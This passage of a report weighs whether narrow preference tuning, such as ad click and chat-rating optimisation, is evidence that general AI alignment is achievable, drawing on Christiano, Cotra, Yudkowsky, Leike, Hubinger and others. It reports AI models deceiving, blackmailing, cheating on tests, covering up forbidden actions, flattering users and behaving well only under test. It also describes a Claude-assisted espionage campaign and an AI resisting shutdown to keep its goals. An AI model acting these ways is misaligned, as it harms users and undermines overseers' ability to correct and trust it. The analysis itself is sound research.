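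The team then added examples in which the model corrected users about capital cities, but it still agreed with mistakes about divisors. Only adding corrections about divisors stopped this. In a separate experiment with bad medical advice, mixing about 300 good examples into the training data gave little protection. Applying a KL penalty on those same examples worked better.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods for ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that a fix can extend beyond the tests used to develop it, but becoming less deceptive on a new test is a smaller step than becoming kinder after being trained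 not to deceive.

Anthropic's experience suggests that narrow training does not yet usually transfer widely. Nearly all the safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted of chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why those models misbehaved when they had tools and could act. Seven months after that work appeared, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment is a judgement from inside the company rather than an experimental result, and it is compatible with "Teaching Claude Why" because that work reports the best of many attempts.

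### Have clicks or ratings had this effect?

In the papers on their tuned systems, Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and Chai report no gain in honesty or safety on unrelated tasks. The successful experiments used examples that people chose or wrote because they showed good conduct. But a careless copywriter can write a clear, honest advert when the product is good, so even the best adverts may teach a model little about honesty.

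Training on popular tastes or upvoted chemistry answers did less damage than training on their opposites, but it didn't improve the models. The closest result to a benefit was that some of the "cold" models in the warmth study made fewer factual errors. However, the researchers had chosen the cold style themselves, and the improvement was in accuracy, not in conduct generally.

Ratings that customers give after they know the outcome seem the most promising commercial signal, because a dishonest assistant is less likely to get good ones. To test whether honesty learned this way spreads to other tasks, a company could train one copy of a model on these later ratings and another on immediate ones, then check whether each admits its mistakes when writing code. The original model would need to hide such mistakes fairly often, or there would be no improvement to measure. The company should also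 phrase some of the test questions like a shop conversation and others differently, in case the model had learned to be honest only with customers.

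## Does success on narrow preferences show that general alignment is achievable?

The companies that tune models for clicks and chats haven't reported tests of this kind, so anyone who draws a wider lesson from their success has to rely partly on argument. Even leading pessimists accept that general alignment is possible in principle, so the lesson has to go further than that. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any of the difficulties he lists would defeat human scientists who had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither. The harder question is whether narrow success should make us more confident that people will solve the general problem in the time and with the number of attempts they actually get.

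### Help with short-term goals

Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment team until 2021, describes two kinds of system in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious learner would work out what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to carry on after the person had died, or to rebuild civilisation if humanity disappeared. A narrow learner would pick up only the goals that the person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment. Christiano thinks researchers have dismissed the narrow kind too quickly, for roughly this reason:

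1. People with AI assistants that help them reach their short-term goals could form and carry out very sophisticated plans.
2. They could also use this help to think about what they value in the long run, and to correct their mistakes as they went.
3. So it may be enough for AI systems to help with short-term goals, without ever learning people's deepest values.

If this is right, narrow value learning would make even superintelligent systems much easier to control.

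Rohin Shah developed the idea in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), but defined it differently. In his definition, a narrow learner behaves as people want in one domain and isn't expected to cope with new circumstances. He ranks such systems by the range of situations they can handle. A system that learns what food somebody likes is near the bottom, and one that learns a person's life goals and helps achieve them is much higher. A system that behaves well on every possible input is at the top, and is close to ambitious value learning. When a reader pointed out that the two definitions differ, Shah agreed, but said they seemed to describe the same thing.

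The difference matters a great deal for adverts. Christiano's assistant has modest goals, but it has to understand what people are trying to do in most parts of their lives. AdLlama is narrow in Shah's sense because it does one kind of task, but it isn't much like Christiano's assistant, since the people whose clicks trained it never asked it for help. Christiano's conclusion therefore doesn't support the idea that tuning for clicks is enough.

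Shah explains that the top of his ranking is so hard to reach because it involves situations that nobody has met before. People haven't yet developed the criteria for judging what is good in those situations, so a system has nothing to learn from, and more click data wouldn't supply the criteria. Developers therefore may not be able to start with adverts and work their way up, as the ranking might suggest.

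Christiano's second premise also assumes that the assistant's help leaves people's judgement intact. If the assistant flatters them or changes what they want, as Bob's feed did, we can't rely on their later reflection to correct the assistant's mistakes.

### Practice on tasks that are hard to judge

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case for learning from narrow tasks in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her argument was:

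1. People will eventually have to supervise models that are more capable than they are.
2. Some models can already outdo some people at particular tasks.
3. So helping those people to supervise those models is practice for the long-run problem.

Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3. The model's training text contained far more about illness than a typical Reddit user knows, but when asked for advice, it tended to imitate a random person on the internet. Cotra wanted ways to get the model's best advice and to check that it was the best the model could give.

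Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, people who know English but hardly any French would train a model to translate between the two, using a dictionary and other AI tools. Researchers would then compare this model with one trained by people fluent in both languages. The test would be worthless if the fluent speakers contributed anything to the first model. If the two models are equally good, the same tools might still work when no human expert is better than the model.

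By Cotra's standards, tuning adverts for clicks hardly counts as practice for general alignment. The more obvious the training signal, the less a project interests her, so she excludes AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from wins and losses. A click is just as obvious a signal, since the platform records it automatically, without human judgement. She also says that an engineer using human feedback to improve Facebook's news feed would be much less likely to stay focused on questions that matter in the long run.

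An advert project could meet her standard if it aimed at something harder to judge. Suppose ordinary readers, helped by AI tools, judged whether adverts for medicines were accurate, and a company trained a model on their verdicts. Pharmacists who took no part in the training could then check the model's adverts. If these were as accurate as adverts from a model trained by the pharmacists, the company would have learned something about supervising a model that knows more than its judges.

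The most serious of several objections Cotra anticipated is that practice on weaker models might never reveal a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well during training because it has worked out that it must, then causes harm once it is free to. Cotra accepted that her proposals weren't designed to find this, but she expected milder versions to appear first, which researchers could study. She also thought a significant part of the danger came from more mundane failures.

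Another objection was that this sounds like ordinary product development. Cotra replied that a company would pick easy tasks, use the best judges available and rely on product-specific tricks, whereas sandwiching excludes the best judges by design. She therefore didn't expect companies to do enough of this work unprompted. She thought OpenAI's 2020 project on summaries might have come a year or more later if Christiano, who was worried about long-term risks, hadn't led it.

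Commenters at the time were more worried about the judging, because people often approve of work that only looks good, and such work makes for impressive demonstrations. One commenter compared sandwiching to a business owner who doesn't know the law drafting a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The result is usually worse than a contract by an owner who also knew the law. This is a good reason to doubt that sandwiching will be easy, and an even better reason not to count click tuning as practice, because click tuning has no expert check.

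### Basic methods first

Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Before then, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train systems on costly human judgements. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argues that researchers can't study how a basic method fails until somebody has built it. He also argues that RLHF shares many parts with more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge.

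This argument doesn't depend on success. Ziegler's copying model, Gao's falling curves and version 12 of Meta's chat model were all failures, and researchers learned from each. Narrow tasks are a good place to fail because the failures do little damage and researchers can measure them.

One drawback of better tuning methods is that they make AI more useful, which may speed up its development. Christiano guesses that his own work in those years brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A reader replied that ChatGPT alone had set off a race equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment, and that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought ordinary supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

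He also warns against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. He thinks each project needs an argument that it helps with an important failure, such as answers that people can't check or a model that withholds information it has. Microsoft's penalty for unsupported selling phrases might pass a mild version of this test because it corrected a fault that the click reward had made worse, but a rise in click-through rate wouldn't.

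### Safe conditions and dangerous ones

Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* concerns distribution shift, which is a change between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which it is used. In outline:

1. Developers can train and test a system only in conditions where they would survive its mistakes.
2. A system able to cause a catastrophe will act in very different conditions, partly because it is more capable.
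3. Good behaviour in safe conditions may not carry over to dangerous ones.
4. Nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone.
5. So a system could pass every test and still fail on the first occasion that really matters.

The evidence from narrow tuning mostly supports the third premise. Meta's reward model for live chats did no better than chance within two months, even though the product and the task stayed the same. The effects of fine-tuning, good or bad, also tend to fade on questions further from the training data. Statistical guarantees from testing don't extend to such questions either. If a company sees no failures in 10,000 test replies, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, but only for prompts from the same source as the test prompts.

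Meta could recover from such failures by retraining, because they did little harm. The argument therefore depends heavily on the second and fourth premises, and on how suddenly dangerous conditions would arrive. If each generation of models is only a little more capable than the last, developers can see small failures first and adjust. In 2022, Soares instead expected a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly become far more general but its alignment doesn't generalise nearly as well.

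Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), takes the opposite view. He thinks developers can fail many times and still be all right, because progress has been extremely smooth and because new models cost too much and improve too slowly in training for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage. Success with adverts can't settle this disagreement, since an advert model is never in a position where a single mistake would be catastrophic.

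### The same replies for different reasons

A model can fail in new situations even if its replies in training were faultless, because different aims can produce the same replies. Suppose one shop assistant tries to please customers and another tries to serve their interests. If the most pleasing reply is also the most helpful for 990 customers out of 1,000, nobody could tell which assistant was which from those 990 customers' ratings, however high they were.

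Only the other ten can reveal the difference. One of them might be about to buy a television she can't afford. Which assistant she rates higher may depend on when the company asks her, as in Liang's simulated shop. The average ratings could be excellent either way.

Two models that always behave alike are equally good, but a model that aims to please people and one that aims to help them would behave alike only when both aims called for the same reply. The aims often call for different replies when the subject is an illness, a risky investment or a delusion. A developer can therefore learn more from a few hundred cases chosen because the two aims conflict than from a million ordinary chats. Even these cases may not work with a model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour to pass them.

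### A product that people like

Dai (2023), in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, doubts that leading AI companies are working on the right problem, because they need to sell products. RLHF suits that need well, and Dai calls focus groups the original version of it. Making a product people will pay for is a different problem from preventing long-term harm, so a chatbot's popularity is little evidence of progress on preventing that harm.

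The conclusion is too strong because the two problems overlap. A chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult people sells better and is also somewhat better aligned. A method can also work for purposes the company funding it never considered.

The argument is more convincing as a claim about which faults get fixed. A company has good reason to correct the faults that customers notice and much less reason to look for the rest. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o only after users had mocked it. Dai gives an example of a less visible fault. Given only an imaginary Asian student's sex and the first letter of her name, chatbots trained not to use racial slurs still described her as a shy and diligent girl called Mei. Dai argues that the methods of the time showed how to make a chatbot that sounds good, but not how to make one that is good.

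The pseudonymous writer plex separates the two problems even more sharply in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), arguing that making Claude friendly is not the same as making a superintelligence safe to build. The post suggests the terms "local" and "asymptotic" alignment to distinguish them. Dai reaches a similar conclusion but worries that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, whereas plex worries that good products draw attention away from extinction.

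This report's definition of general alignment lies between these. A well-made general assistant can meet part of it, and it doesn't require controlling a superintelligence.

### Well-behaved parts and harmful wholes

Suppose one model writes accurate adverts for high-interest loans, and another shows each advert to the people most likely to click on it. Both do their jobs well, but together they may find the people most desperate for money, and no test of either model alone would show this.

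Kind (2025) points out in *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* that a language model is only one part of an AI system, which also includes prompts, tools, stored information and often other models. A harmful task can be split into pieces that each look harmless. Kind cites a cyber-espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic, in which the attackers gave Claude such pieces and told it that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm.

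Kind gives two more reasons success with today's models may not carry over. Future systems may not use language models at all, and alignment training is optional, so other developers can skip or undo it. On the other hand, whatever coordinates a complicated task needs to see most of it, and so may be able to notice that the whole is harmful. In the espionage case, people seem to have done at least some of the coordination. If a well-aligned model had to coordinate the whole task, splitting it up might not be enough to hide the harm.

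Good models aren't sufficient for a good system, but this doesn't show that good systems are out of reach. It means somebody has to test the whole system for harm. Companies already know how to test whole systems, because an A/B test measures the combined effect of the model, the delivery system and everything else, but in advertising they have mostly used A/B tests to count clicks and sales.

### What researchers learned from general assistants

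By 2025 researchers could test general assistants directly instead of inferring their behaviour from that of advert models. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He had been nervous early in 2025 because larger-scale reinforcement learning seemed to be producing models that cheated on tests, lied and would blackmail people in experiments. Over the next few months the trend reversed. In automated audits, where one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result, the Claude models released in September did much better than those released in May, and November's did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved.

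Leike's main lesson is that simple fixes work well. Anthropic made some new training examples, prompts and reward data aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards such behaviour fell to nearly zero in tests. However, Kutasov and colleagues later found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations, which weakens this example. The steady improvement in the audits is better evidence, because the audits cover many kinds of behaviour.

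Leike doesn't claim that this solves the problem for systems much more capable than people. He wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models produced. But he thinks they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could check its work because it is in their own field, and the model could then take on the harder problem.

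A reader of Leike's post objected to this plan because human science corrects itself partly through different groups making different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same one. Averaging many reward models fails for the same reason when their errors are correlated. Research also involves too many small judgements for people to check them all, from what to plot to which results look interesting.

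Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tries to find flaws in its alignment work, agrees with Leike about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he calls most of them "pretty well aligned". He is still worried because he thinks the hard parts of alignment are still to come. The table gives three ways he thought a model might develop bad aims, with his estimates from early 2024 of the chance that each would be catastrophic.

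| How bad aims might arise | Estimate in early 2024 | What Hubinger had seen by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From the first stage of training on text | 5–10% | Little sign of it; now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a harmful persona | 10–15% | Several cases, all easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Hardly any such training yet |

He worries most about the last row. A model trained to run a company for years would do better if it gained money and influence and avoided being shut down. A model with long-term goals of its own would also have a reason to behave well in training, so that nobody changed those goals. Rewards would then no longer correct it, because its behaviour would already look perfect.

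On this view, most systems tuned for clicks and chats are very weak evidence about general alignment. AdLlama's task ends after one advert, and Meta rewarded its companion model for each reply separately. A companion rewarded for keeping a user for a year would be much closer to what Hubinger fears.

A reply to Hubinger on the Alignment Forum disputes his claim that there has been little evidence about the hard parts of alignment, because some pessimists had expected intelligence to come with ruthless pursuit of a goal, and the methods used to build today's models have shown that it doesn't always. This is a fair point against those pessimists, but it is weaker against Hubinger, who already thought that training on text alone would be fairly safe and worries about long tasks instead.

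Other researchers drew very different conclusions from the same period. According to Transformer, Garriga-Alonso left his job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research still expected many methods to start failing once models became far more capable than people. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thought safe AI was possible but that companies wouldn't build it without regulation, because their systems would have to become millions of times safer.

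Russell's position shows that whether general alignment is achievable is a separate question from whether it is likely to be achieved. Leike wrote in January, and by December 2026 Lindsey, at the same company, was warning that alignment training often generalises poorly.

### How far should a narrow success move us?

We can put rough numbers on the question with Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise a belief in the light of new evidence. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that general alignment is easy and a 50% chance that it is hard. A company now tries to tune a model to some narrow preference. Let's say that this works 95% of the time if general alignment is easy, and 90% of the time if it is hard. These figures are invented. The chance that general alignment is easy then becomes

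after a success: (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51

after a failure: (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.33

A success on narrow preferences raises our belief that general alignment is achievable by about one percentage point, because we expected success whether or not general alignment is hard. A failure lowers that belief by 17 points, because failure is twice as likely if general alignment is hard than if it isn't. The method isn't biased towards pessimism, because successes are common enough that their small increases offset the larger decreases from failures, and on average our belief stays at 50%.

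The asymmetry comes from assuming that narrow projects nearly always succeed, but slightly less often if general alignment is hard. Other assumptions give different results:

| What we assume about narrow projects | Success if general alignment is easy | Success if it is hard | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They nearly always work | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| They often fail for ordinary reasons, such as noisy data | 70% | 65% | 52% | 46% |
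| They need much the same skills as general alignment | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| They have no connection with general alignment | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

An optimist would defend something like the third row. Many researchers once doubted that training on human judgements was practical at all, so its success was informative. If machines couldn't learn what people want, the early results might well have been different. But someone who revised their belief when RLHF first worked shouldn't revise it again for each new product that uses it.

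A pessimist such as Yudkowsky would probably choose the last row, arguing that the hard part of the problem doesn't arise in narrow tasks. This is a reasonable position, but anyone who holds it can't treat GPT-4o's flattery or Microsoft's false promises of free shipping as bad news about general alignment either. Similarly, if optimists put such failures down to bad luck or carelessness, which could happen whether general alignment is easy or hard, they should also give less weight to the successes.

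Each repeated success adds only a little evidence. With the original figures, it would take 41 independent successes to raise our belief from 50% to 90%. The successes in adverts and chat are far from independent, because the companies use similar models and nearly the same methods. Companies also choose what to publish. If a company makes three independent attempts and reports only that at least one worked, our belief rises from 50% to 50.02%, because at least one success was almost certain whether or not general alignment is achievable.

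Success would be more informative if a project had to raise clicks, keep the adverts accurate and leave the model's answers to unrelated questions no worse. Suppose projects meet this stricter definition 70% of the time if general alignment is easy and 30% of the time if it is hard. A success would then raise our belief that it is easy from 50% to 70%, and a failure would lower it to 30%. Meta hasn't reported the tests needed to tell whether AdLlama meets the definition.
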